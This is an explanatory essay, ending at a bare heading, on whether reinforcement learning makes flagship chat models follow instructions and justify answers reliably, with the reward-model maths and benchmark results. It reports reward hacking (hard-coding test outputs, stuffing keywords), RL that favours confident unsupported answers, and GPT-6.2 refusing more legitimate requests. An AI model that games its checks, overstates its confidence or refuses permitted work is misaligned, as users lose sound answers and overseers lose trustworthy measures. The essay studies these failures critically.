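# Does reinforcement learning make flagship chat models follow instructions and justify their answers reliably?

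## The claim, and how chat models are trained by reward

Large language models are programs that write text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Companies that turn them into chat assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, finish the training with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Writers on the field often credit this stage with the good behaviour of each new flagship chat model, meaning a developer's main general-purpose conversational model at a given time.

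Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) make the claim in about its strongest form in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*. They write that each new flagship model, with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama-3 Instruct and Claude-3.5 as examples, relies on "increasingly refined reinforcement learning signals" to follow directions, maintain proper formatting and give well-justified responses "with exceptional reliability". The sentence ends their discussion of instruction following and is unchanged in the 2026 revision. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) make a weaker claim in another survey, *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*. They write that training centred on reinforcement learning has markedly improved how models understand intentions, follow instructions and reason, which could be true even if the models still fail often.

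Srivastava and Aggarwal give no score to support their sentence. They cite one source for each model: OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o (a developer's report of tests on a model at release), Google's announcement of Gemini 2.0, Meta's paper on Llama 3 and Anthropic's announcement of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All four are developers' accounts of their own products. The survey's tables of benchmark results cover open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and include only the Llama 3 family among the four named models. Llama models have the best scores there in school mathematics and coding, but not in instruction following. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 picks the better of two answers, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct comes fifth of seven with a win rate of 34.4%. The closest thing to a direct test compares a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 2023 before and after RL on human preferences.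 Its score on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, was 38.46 before and 38.53 after, but results from such a small, old model are weak evidence about any flagship, in either direction.

The account of how developers trained the four models is also less well supported than it looks. Srivastava and Aggarwal write that Google adds schema validators (programs that check whether output has the required structure) to the reward for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and they cite *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) as having shown this. But Lu and colleagues describe their own experiment, on a set of tasks named SchemaBench. It shows that such a reward is feasible but doesn't show that Google used it.

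To be fair to Srivastava and Aggarwal, they are more sceptical elsewhere. The 2026 revision adds a closing section of opinion in which they observe models optimising more and more for length, formatting and confident tone at the expense of what the user meant. It's hard to square that with exceptional reliability. Perhaps the sentence about flagships describes what developers aim their rewards at, and the wording ran ahead of it. But it reads as a statement of fact, and as one it has five parts that can come apart:

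- The model follows directions. The usual unit of measurement is the constraint, one checkable requirement in a prompt, such as a word limit or a forbidden word. The way of counting matters a lot here. An answer that meets four constraints out of five scores 80% by constraint, and zero if only complete success counts.
- It keeps to the requested format, for instance valid JSON (a text format that lets programs exchange data) or a table with three columns. Strictly this is a special case of following directions. It deserves its own heading because software often reads the output, and one misplaced bracket can make the whole answer useless.
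- Its answers are justified. A justified answer is correct on the available evidence and no more confident than that evidence allows, and its stated reasons and sources really do support it. A right answer with an invented citation fails this test, and so does a lucky guess that the model states as certain.
- It does all this reliably, that is, on every repeat, rewording and turn of a task. Average success is a much weaker property: a model that succeeds 95% of the time gets through ten independent attempts without a failure only about 60% of the time.
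- RL is the cause. Between one flagship and the next a developer may change the size of the model, the text it learns from, the example answers and the rewards all together, so a better successor doesn't by itself show what made it better.

The four named models date from 2024. Since the sentence speaks of each new flagship, though, their successors are fair tests of it too.

### From imitation to reward

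Training starts with pre-training, in which the model learns grammar, facts and many skills by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a large body of text. But Ouyang, Wu and colleagues pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions. Given a question, a model fresh from pre-training may well continue with three more questions, because some web pages list questions one after another.

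Ouyang and colleagues introduced InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model whose training method many later chat models adopted. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier language model, to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. This stage is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Next, the contractors ranked alternative answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer people would prefer. The last stage needed no human judgements. The fine-tuned model answered prompts from a set of 31,000, the reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifted the fine-tuned model towards answers with higher scores. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

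The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to a GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons. GPT-3 had been through neither SFT nor RL, so the 85% reflects the combined effect of both stages. On tasks where the answer should contain only material from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues also reported that InstructGPT could still ignore an instruction, invent a fact or miss a false premise in the question.

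Mechanically, RL is closer to SFT than the names suggest. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the basic RL update as the same update that imitation uses, except that it is applied to the model's own responses, each weighted in proportion to its reward. The practical difference is that SFT trains the model towards answers somebody chose for the training set, whereas RL can push it towards any answer that scores well, including one that nobody wrote or would endorse after checking it.

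### What the reward model learns, and what training does with it

People are inconsistent when they give answers marks on a scale, and steadier when they say which of two answers is better, so RLHF usually starts from pairs. Take a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The reward model gives each answer a number $r$, and the standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the difference between the two numbers fixes the chance that a rater prefers the first:

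$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training then adjusts the reward model to make the verdicts in the data as probable as possible, which means minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all the pairs. A gap of 0.5 between two answers corresponds to raters preferring the higher one about 62% of the time, and a gap of 2 to about 88%. If the reward model has a pair the wrong way round by 0.5, that pair adds 0.97 to the loss; the right way round, it adds 0.47. The loss contains a prompt, two answers and a verdict. The rater's reasons don't appear in it, and neither does the truth. If raters preferred an answer because it was correct, the reward model has some chance of learning to reward correctness. If they preferred it because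 it looked thorough, the reward model learns to reward that, and the formula is the same in both cases.

The next step trains the chat model against those scores, with a brake. Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the same probability in the reference model, normally the model as SFT left it. Training looks for the $\pi$ that maximises

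$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new model's answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they diverge, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is meant partly to keep the language fluent. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) adds that it keeps the model's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, since the scores may mean very little far outside that range.

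This objective has an exact solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) writes as

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Solve the formula for the reward, which gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$, and put that into the objective. What comes out is $\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is never negative and reaches zero only at $\pi = \pi^*$, so no other choice can do better.

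The ideal end state multiplies each answer's earlier probability by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. For example, suppose that $\beta$ is 0.25 and that after SFT a model has two ways of answering a question. One is a careful answer that states what the evidence supports and where evidence is lacking, with a reference probability of 0.7 and a reward of 1.0. The other is a confident answer without support, with a reference probability of 0.3 and a reward of 1.5.

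$$\text{careful: } 0.7 \times e^{1.0/0.25} = 0.7 \times 54.6 \approx 38.2$$

$$\text{unsupported: } 0.3 \times e^{1.5/0.25} = 0.3 \times 403.4 \approx 121.0$$

Dividing the second number by the sum of the two gives 0.76. So a model that gave the careful answer 70% of the time before RL gives the unsupported one 76% of the time after it.

The reward gap behind this is only 0.5, which under the Bradley–Terry assumption means that raters preferred the confident, unsupported answer in 62 comparisons out of 100. Training has turned this mild preference into the model's usual behaviour. The result depends heavily on $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$ the unsupported answer rises only from 30% to 41%, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it passes 98%. The penalty also stops the shift at 76%. On the penalised objective, the unchanged model scores 1.15, always giving the unsupported answer scores 1.20, and the 76% mixture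 scores 1.27.

Real training involves more than two possible answers and only approaches the optimum, so 76% is not a forecast, but the direction of the change carries over. RL raises whatever the reward measures, and it does so just as effectively when the reward is right. If the two rewards are swapped, so that the careful answer gets 1.5, the same arithmetic raises the probability of that answer from 70% to about 95%. Whether RL produces well-justified answers therefore depends on whether the reward is higher for answers that are better justified.

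Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solve the same formula for the reward. Since the optimum ties reward to probability, the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ can replace the reward in the pairwise loss, where the constant $Z$ cancels. The chat model can then learn directly from the preference pairs, with no separate reward model and no sampling of fresh answers. As in the example, the raters' verdicts still decide which answers become more probable under direct preference optimisation (DPO). But DPO makes it harder to tell whether RL caused a model's behaviour. Srivastava and Aggarwal count DPO among the RL techniques and list Llama 3.1 70B Instruct as trained with both PPO and DPO, but on the definition of RL above (the model produces answers and each answer gets a score), DPO from a fixed set of pairs isn't RL.

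### Where the reward comes from

The formulas are indifferent to the origin of $r$. In practice it has three main sources. The first is human preference, by way of a reward model. Another is a program or a known answer that decides the score, as in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The remaining one is a rubric, a list of criteria that someone writes for one prompt, together with a judge model, a language model that grades the answer against the list. They pick up different things:

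| Source of the reward | Directions | Format | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preference | Whatever raters check; weak on counts and small omissions | What a reader notices; hidden syntax errors slip through | How well justified the answer looks to the rater |
| Checking program | Constraints that someone can write as code | Exact | Final answers with a known solution; the reasons go unchecked |
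| Rubric and judge model | Any criterion on the list, subject to the judge's errors | Most of it, though a program is more exact | Reasons and caveats on the list; sources only if the judge can look them up |

A user might ask a chat model whether two medicines are safe together and request a reply in under 100 words, as JSON with one field for the answer and one for a source. The model might return a short yes and cite a journal article that doesn't exist.

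A human rater can tell at a glance that a reply is on topic, short and clear. No other source of reward covers such a wide range of qualities, many of which nobody could write down in advance. But the rater may not count the words, and can't tell an invented reference from a real one without searching for it. A rater who is in a hurry or prefers confident answers will approve the invented one. The ratings also reflect the preferences of particular people. Ouyang and colleagues state that their procedure aligned the model with a specific group, mostly their own contractors and researchers, and they did not claim to capture human values in general. Continued optimisation against a learned reward can also keep raising that reward after a held-out, more trustworthy measure has levelled off or begun to fall, as Srivastava and Aggarwal describe.

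A checking program can count words and validate JSON more reliably than any rater. Lu and colleagues considered a pass-or-fail reward for validity but chose a finer-grained validator, which gives the model a more detailed signal. But the reply about the medicines passes every check so far, since it is short, it parses and its source field contains text. *RL-Struct* (2025), which trains models for structured output with separate rewards for structure and for correct content, reports that the model first learns to produce valid structure, and that its content becomes more accurate only once the structure is stable. Early in such a run, a format check alone would have given high scores to answers whose content was still poor.

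Where a known answer exists, as in mathematics, a program can check correctness too, which is the great strength of RLVR. But it still checks only the result. Srivastava and Aggarwal note that rewarding final answers can reinforce correct answers that came from wrong reasoning, which is a serious gap for anyone who wants justified answers. In a summary table, they also credit RLVR with eliminating reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a loophole without doing the task. But when discussing code, they describe how a model can write a program that hard-codes the outputs the known tests expect. In that case, the checker works perfectly, but its specification is wrong, so the model can still exploit it.

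A rubric can cover qualities that a program can't check. For the medicines example, the items might be whether the reply mentions the known interaction, whether it advises talking to a pharmacist, whether the source supports the answer, and whether the reply stays under 100 words. The judge model marks each item, and the reward is typically a weighted share of the items met, so a half-good answer earns more than a bad one. Of the three sources of reward, only this one can address the quality of reasons directly and at scale. One weakness is that a model gains nothing from a good quality the rubric leaves out. Another is that a judge without a search tool can only assess whether a reference looks plausible, and language models are very good at producing plausible text. A judge may also share blind spots with the model it grades, especially if the two had similar training. Srivastava and Aggarwal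 raise a similar concern about AI feedback in general, warning that a grader's biases can pass into the trained model and grow. They also report that models trained on AI preferences did about as well as models trained on human ones in head-to-head comparisons of summaries and dialogue. This suggests that AI feedback could save money, but it is weaker evidence about whether the answers are true, because such comparisons also measure which answer an evaluator prefers.

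Developers can combine the three, using a program to check the word count, a rubric to grade the reasons and a reward model to score the tone. The total reward then depends on how much weight each score gets. If good formatting is easier to achieve than sound sourcing, a model can raise its total for quite a while by improving only its formatting.

Reliability is missing from the table because none of the three measures it. Each score belongs to one answer, and the objective averages over answers. That average does push in the right direction, since a model collects the full reward for a word limit only if it always keeps to it. But the push weakens as success becomes common. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an RL algorithm from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, shows this clearly. It samples several answers to the same prompt and gives each one an advantage of

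$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}$$

where $\mu$ is the average reward in the group and $s$ the standard deviation. When every answer in the group gets the same reward there is nothing to compare, and the learning signal disappears. Srivastava and Aggarwal put the typical group at 64 answers or more. With a pass-or-fail reward and a model that already succeeds 99% of the time, about 53% of groups of 64 contain no failure at all, and the model learns nothing from them. The prompts and wordings that a developer left out of training get no direct push of any kind.

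## Following directions

A chat model follows directions when it does what the user asked, within the limits the user set. Most requests combine a task, such as summarising a report, with constraints on how to do it. Constraints are much easier to score than tasks, so most published figures on instruction following measure how well models meet constraints.

An instruction-following score may count single constraints or whole requests, and counting whole requests gives lower scores. If a model meets each constraint with probability $p$, and its misses are independent, it meets all $n$ constraints in a request with probability $p^n$. At 90% per constraint, it would fully satisfy 81% of requests with two constraints and 59% of requests with five. Real misses tend to cluster because some requests are harder than others, so the drop is usually smaller.

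An answer can also meet every constraint and still be useless. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a model that had learned to prioritise the constraints. The prompt asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and requires the answer to contain four keywords, use the word "interview" at least five times, highlight six passages and run to at least 972 words. The model replied by repeating the required words in bold, which a program that looks for those words will find.

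Part of the remedy is to score requirements that users leave unstated because they seem obvious. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of open models built mainly for Arabic, describes a rule that does this. An answer that is incoherent, very repetitive or in the wrong language gets zero even if it meets every explicit constraint, so the flower shop answer would fail.

Other conflicts have no obvious solution. If a user wants a tiramisu recipe in which no word occurs twice, a model can either write a poor recipe or break the rule. Pyatkin and colleagues found that many models prioritise the recipe, while Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, tends to prioritise the constraint. Users would differ on which they prefer, so a score on constraints partly measures which one a model prioritises.

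### What a program can check

IFEval checks whether a response meets explicit constraints and does not assess whether it serves the user's intent. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the test because human grading was slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, while grading by a language model was only as good as the grader. The test uses 25 types of constraint that a short program can check. Some set a length in words, sentences or paragraphs. Others require or forbid certain keywords, specify the language of the answer, forbid commas or capital letters, require JSON or an exact number of bullet points, or prescribe the closing phrase. The researchers added one to three constraints to a simple task, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and reword the rest, and then checked and edited every prompt by hand. The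 finished test has 541 prompts.

Under strict scoring, the program checks the answer exactly as the model gave it. An email that must end with a certain phrase fails if the phrase is in bold, because the asterisks that make text bold count as extra characters. Loose scoring repeats each check on eight versions of the answer: the original and those made by removing the asterisks, the first line, the last line or any combination of these. The constraint counts as met if any version passes. Both kinds of scoring can count single constraints (instruction-level accuracy) or whole prompts (prompt-level accuracy), so each model gets four scores.

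For example, a user might ask which houseplant suits a dark flat, in at most 30 words, without commas and with "Happy growing." as the exact ending. Suppose the model answers:

```
Sure, here it is:
A snake plant copes with low light and needs water only every two or three weeks.
**Happy growing.**
```

| Constraint | Strict scoring | Loose scoring |
|---|---|---|
| At most 30 words | Met (22 words) | Met |
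| No commas | Broken by "Sure," | Met without the first line |
| Ends with "Happy growing." | Broken by the asterisks | Met without the asterisks |

Under strict scoring, this answer has an instruction-level accuracy of 33% and a prompt-level accuracy of 0%. Under loose scoring, both are 100%. None of these scores depends on what the answer recommends.

The loose score can also be too generous. If the limit were 20 words, the 22-word answer would still pass, because removing the first line leaves only 18. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this kind of error and treat loose scoring as a complement to strict scoring. Which score is fairer depends on who reads the answer. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) gives the example of correct JSON after a polite opening line, which fails under strict scoring but passes under loose scoring. A person would hardly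 mind the opening line, but a program that expects JSON would stop at the first word.

In November 2023, GPT-4 met every constraint in 76.9% of prompts under strict scoring and 79.3% under loose scoring. It met 83.6% and 85.4% of individual constraints. A year later, the *Sabiá-3 Technical Report* (2024) reported whole-prompt scores of 83.7% strict and 88.4% loose for GPT-4o, one of the four flagships that Srivastava and Aggarwal credit with exceptional reliability. GPT-4o therefore failed about one prompt in six under strict scoring, although each prompt in the test had at most three constraints, all simple.

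Scores have risen since then, and Pyatkin and colleagues describe IFEval as saturated by 2025, with many leading models above 80%, including some with only 2 billion parameters. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model specifically to follow constraints of this kind, and it scored 92.2%. Since a model that small can score so close to the maximum, IFEval is not useful for comparing flagship models.

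### Constraints outside the usual list

To test whether a high IFEval score reflects a general skill, Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 58 new types of constraint, each with its own checking program, and combined them with real requests from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. They used requests left out of WildChat's public release, so that models were unlikely to have seen them in training. The resulting test, IFBench, has 300 prompts. One constraint requires two statements for every question, another requires every $N$th word to be in French, and a third requires the use of every standard punctuation mark, including the interrobang (?!).

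Models scored much lower on IFBench than on IFEval. Tülu 3 8B, an open model, dropped from 82.4% to 28.9%, and GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet all scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit, meaning that they have learned IFEval's 25 types of constraint and not how to follow constraints in general. The number of constraints can't explain the drop, since IFBench prompts contain at most two and IFEval prompts up to three. Training data could plausibly cause the overfitting. Nvidia generated training data for its Nemotron-4 340B model by combining synthetic instructions with constraints from IFEval's list, according to the model's technical report.

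But the new constraints are also harder. Pyatkin and colleagues chose challenging ones on purpose, and most people would find it harder to keep a fixed ratio of statements to questions than to avoid commas. The drop from 82% to 29% therefore reflects both unfamiliarity and difficulty. Human scores on both tests would help to separate the two. The best evidence for overfitting comes from a training run that kept the same types of constraint and changed only the numbers. For example, models trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20 did worse than models trained on the tested range. A model that had learned to count sentences would not have this problem. So overfitting seems real, but it's unclear how much of the drop it explains.

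Newer models do much better. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their developers, runs IFBench on each major release. Ai2, the institute behind the benchmark, published the leading scores in May 2026 in *Why Artificial Analysis uses Ai2's IFBench instruction-following eval*:

| Model | Developer | IFBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | xAI | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | 81.3% |
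| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Google | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Google | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 73.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and 4.5 Haiku | Anthropic | 54.3% to 58.6% |

The rise from below 50% to around 80% in about a year is good evidence that something improved, though it has the same weakness as the earlier rise on IFEval. Ai2 has published IFBench, so the newest models may already be familiar with its constraints. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis doubts that developers have trained for it much. He thinks they concentrate on coding and tool use, where gains carry over to other tasks, and that complex instruction following rarely improves as a by-product. He also says that most tests in his company's index saturate within about six months, but that IFBench hasn't. His explanation is reasonable, but he presumably can't see the developers'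 training data.

The table fits badly with the idea that every new flagship follows directions better. Anthropic's models score about 20 points below Google's, although Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tie at 57 points on Artificial Analysis's overall index of ability. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash scores slightly higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 beats GPT-5.4 by two points, or about six prompts in a test of 300.

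Claude may prioritize the task over an odd constraint, as many models did with the tiramisu recipe, and this could explain some of the gap. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because Pyatkin and colleagues checked the prompts by hand to exclude cases in which a model could satisfy only the task or only the constraint.

### Instructions that go against habit

Models get some instructions wrong, even though they are easy to understand and carry out, because they ask for something the models have learned not to do. In *Inverse IFEval*, Zhang, Lei, Miao and colleagues (2025) collected 1,012 questions with instructions of this kind, half in English and half in Chinese. Each type of question reverses a convention in the example answers that developers use for SFT. Good example code has comments, so one type asks for code without any. Example advice usually comes as a list, so another asks for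 ten pieces of advice with no list and no paragraph breaks. Others ask for deliberate typing errors, or for exactly five wrong answers to ten easy questions.

Another type presents a flawed question. In one, two workshops assemble 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the user wants to know how many they assemble in 20 days. The answer is 1,520, but the options on offer are 1,516, 1,517, 1,518 and 1,519. A good reply points out that none of them is right. This type rewards a model for seeing past the letter of the request, while the five wrong answers require it to stick to the letter. The overall score averages over both, so the scores by type are more informative:

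| Model (English questions) | Overall | Flawed questions | Unusual formatting | Deliberately wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 75.7% | 56.7% | 68.4% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 73.7% | 60.0% | 72.7% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 70.6% | 53.3% | 56.6% | 86.0% |
| Claude 4 Opus (Anthropic) | 67.2% | 29.6% | 47.5% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 50.3% | 51.9% | 44.8% | 30.8% |

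GPT-5, released after o3, did no better overall in English or in Chinese, where GPT-5 scored 76.0% and o3 scored 76.5%. The differences are small enough to be due to chance. Claude 4 Opus was the best of the five models at giving wrong answers on request but by far the worst at noticing a flawed question, so a single score for following instructions would have hidden this difference.

Rankings also differed between IFEval and Inverse IFEval. Among the models that Zhang and colleagues compared, the instruct version of Qwen3-235B, which answers without first writing out its reasoning, came fifth on IFEval and fifteenth on Inverse IFEval. A version that reasons first scored 54.2% on Inverse IFEval in English, against 40.3% for the instruct version. Other Qwen3 models also scored lower with their reasoning mode switched off.

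Zhang and colleagues attribute these habits to SFT. That seems plausible, but the scores can't establish it because they come from finished models that went through several kinds of training. RL would teach the same habit if the reward model were trained on ratings from people who liked tidy lists.

Some of the instructions also have questionable practical value, such as the request for ten questions with five wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the individual instructions are useful. They compare the test to an IQ test, whose puzzles don't come up in daily life, and argue that it measures how well a model handles requests its training didn't cover. That defence works better for some types of instruction than others. Requests for code without comments, or for plain paragraphs instead of bullet points, are quite ordinary.

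### Earlier turns and system prompts

The tests so far mostly put everything into a single message. In ordinary use, an instruction may come from three messages back, or from a system prompt, which is text a company gives the model before the conversation starts to tell it how to behave. The model then has to keep following the older instruction while it responds to the newer one, and if they conflict, it has to follow whichever has priority. IFBench includes a simple version of this, in which the user gets an answer and then asks the model to rewrite it under a constraint. MultiChallenge, which Deshpande, Sirdeshmukh and colleagues published in 2025, tests models on realistic conversations of several turns.

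*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers complex single requests, conversations of several turns and system prompts. The test has over 1,600 prompts, each with an expert-curated rubric. He and colleagues say this kind of instruction following remains a significant challenge for current models, although RL with rubrics raised their own model's score by 6.7 percentage points.

TechRadar's *I tested ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 to see if it could handle a change of plans* (2026) describes an informal trial of such a task. A reporter asked OpenAI's new model for five weekday dinners for two on a budget of $65. Each had to take under 30 minutes and contain no dairy or seafood. Monday's dinner had to provide leftovers for Wednesday's, Friday's had to be vegetarian, and nothing perishable could be left at the end of the week. The reporter then asked for a Wednesday dinner that could travel and be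 eaten cold, without repeating the earlier conditions. GPT-6.2 adapted Wednesday's chicken wraps and left the rest of the plan unchanged.

The reporter considered this better than what earlier models had done. But it was one conversation, and some of the conditions are hard to verify. The plan's estimated total was within the budget, but the reporter noted that actual grocery prices vary.

### What OpenAI reports about GPT-6.2

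On 23 November 2026, OpenAI began offering GPT-6.2 in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. This version was adapted from GPT-6.2 Sol, the everyday model it had announced six days earlier. Mynavi News' *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal evaluation, GPT-6.2 followed complex instructions 78.1% of the time, up from 62.5% for GPT-6. Failures fell by about two fifths, which is a considerable gain if it holds up, but GPT-6.2 still failed more than a fifth of the time.

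The figure is hard to interpret because the coverage doesn't make clear what counts as success. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI запускает GPT-6.2* (2026) reports that the model met all the requirements in 78.1% of cases, and adds that the result isn't independent. Mynavi News mentions only a rate of following complex instructions. Assuming five constraints per prompt and independent misses, if 78.1% is the share of prompts with every constraint met, the model meets about 95% of individual constraints, compared with about 91% for GPT-6. If 78.1% is instead the share of individual constraints met, only about 29% of prompts come out entirely right under the same assumptions.

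Neither report gives the number of prompts. With 2,000 prompts, each percentage would have a margin of error of about 2 points, far smaller than the 15.6-point gain. With 32 prompts, the margin would be about 15 points. The percentages, 62.5% and 78.1%, match 20 and 25 successes out of 32, but this may well be a coincidence, since many larger tests could produce the same percentages.

The coverage doesn't identify the grader either, or explain how OpenAI selected the prompts. Clubic's *ChatGPT passe à GPT-6.2* (2026) describes them as designed to be difficult for the model, so 78.1% is a poor estimate of its rate on everyday requests, which is presumably higher. If OpenAI picked prompts on which its earlier models had failed, the comparison also favours the newer model. As long as the prompts stay internal, nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the test on GPT-6.2 or run it on a Claude or Gemini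 model.

Clubic also reports a contrary result from OpenAI's evaluation report. On tests of whether the model departs from its default behaviour when a user legitimately asks it to, the success rate fell from 60.6% to 48.6%. When asked to argue for one side of a controversial question, GPT-6.2 is more likely than GPT-6 to add the other side's arguments, even when the task doesn't call for them. Refusals of legitimate requests also rose slightly.

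This resembles the problem in Inverse IFEval, except that OpenAI chose this habit. The choice may have been reasonable, since a model used by so many people perhaps should be slow to write one-sided political arguments. But the tests use requests that OpenAI itself regards as legitimate, and GPT-6.2 follows those less often than its predecessor, GPT-6. It follows directions better than GPT-6 only in keeping to complex constraints, and it is worse at setting its defaults aside.

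The claims for the larger GPT-6.2 Astra are less specific. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) states that the model's slides, spreadsheets and documents follow the user's templates more closely. It also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra more than doubles the pass rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Harvey LAB-AA, a test made of legal assignments in which the finished document has to be accurate and meet every requirement. This does compare two current flagships on whole tasks, but a legal assignment also tests whether the model can find facts and apply them to a brief, so the lead isn't due to instruction following alone. Without the pass rates, the ratio also doesn't show how often either model fails.

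### How far to trust a judge model

When a test includes tone, role or context, a judge model increasingly decides whether an answer complied. In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested how well such judges do. They collected 842 instructions with about five constraints each, and had 16 language models write 6,011 answers. Programs checked compliance where the source benchmark supplied them. For the other instructions, two people judged each answer constraint by constraint. The team then paired the answers and kept only pairs in which one answer met every constraint the other met and at least one more. All the answers to any one instruction came from the same model, so a judge couldn't rely on differences in style between models.

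Wen and colleagues scored the judges with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if a judge puts every pair in the right order, 0 if it gets as many pairs right as wrong, and −1 if it gets every pair wrong. Gemini 3 Pro did best with 0.609, and GPT-5.1 reached 0.525. People who had not helped build the data reached 0.755. Leaving ties aside, 0.609 corresponds to about 80% of pairs in the right order and 0.755 to about 88%.

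Judges are weakest at finding violations. Wen and colleagues report an F1 score for this, which combines the share of reported violations that are real with the share of real violations that are reported. Gemini 3 Pro scores 0.681 and people score 0.744. Their scores for recognising constraints that an answer met are much higher, at 0.909 and 0.923, but these overstate the judges' ability. About 75% of the constraints in the data were met, so a judge that approved everything would score roughly 0.85. Several of the open models score no higher than that.

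Judges were better at checking counts and formats, which a program could often check, than at assessing style or whether an answer fit the situation. They also did worse as the number of constraints grew, in conversations of four or more turns, and on answers from stronger models. Judges did better with a checklist; when they had to compare whole answers without one, Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 0.572 to 0.513, and most other models' scores fell much further.

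Dedicated reward models, the kind used in RLHF, did worst. They worked without a checklist, and none exceeded 0.2. The tested models are public, and developers may have better private ones. Still, a reward model this weak would give a chat model very little extra reward for meeting one more constraint.

People don't agree perfectly on compliance either, as the human score of 0.755 shows, so part of the gap between the judges and a perfect score comes from the instructions themselves. Careful preparation also makes judges more accurate. Zhang and colleagues raised the accuracy of their judging for Inverse IFEval from 88% to 98% by choosing the best judge model for each type of question, adapting the template and adding scoring explanations with examples. The 98% applies only to that benchmark's eight types of question, and a judge for meal plans or legal assignments would need the same work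 again.

How much a judge's errors distort a comparison depends on whether they stay the same from one model to the next. Let $c$ be the true share of constraints that a model meets, $f$ the share of met constraints that the judge wrongly marks as broken, and $m$ the share of violations that it misses. The measured score is then

$$c\,(1-f) + (1-c)\,m$$

Suppose the judge marks 5% of met constraints as violated and misses 30% of violations. A model that meets 80% of constraints then scores 82%, and a successor that meets 90% scores 88.5%. The measured gain is 6.5 points instead of 10, but its direction is correct.

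If the successor is instead no better and still meets 80%, but writes such polished answers that the judge misses 60% of its violations, its score rises to 88%, almost the same as that of the successor that really improved. Wen and colleagues found that answers from stronger models are harder to judge, which makes this a realistic worry. They think such answers are harder to rank partly because they differ less from one another, so the finding doesn't show that this has happened. To rule it out for a particular pair of models, people would have to check a sample of both models' answers by hand and compare how many violations the judge missed in each.

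## Keeping to a requested format

People use the word "formatting" for three things. A program may need output it can read, such as JSON that matches a schema, which lists the fields the JSON must contain and the type of value in each. A person may ask for a layout, such as a table, three paragraphs or no bullet points. And when nobody asks for a layout, the model has to choose one. For machine-readable output, developers can come close to guaranteeing the right form with a method that requires no training. Following a requested layout depends much more on what the model has learned. When the model chooses the layout, it isn't always clear what counts as right.

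### How constrained decoding works

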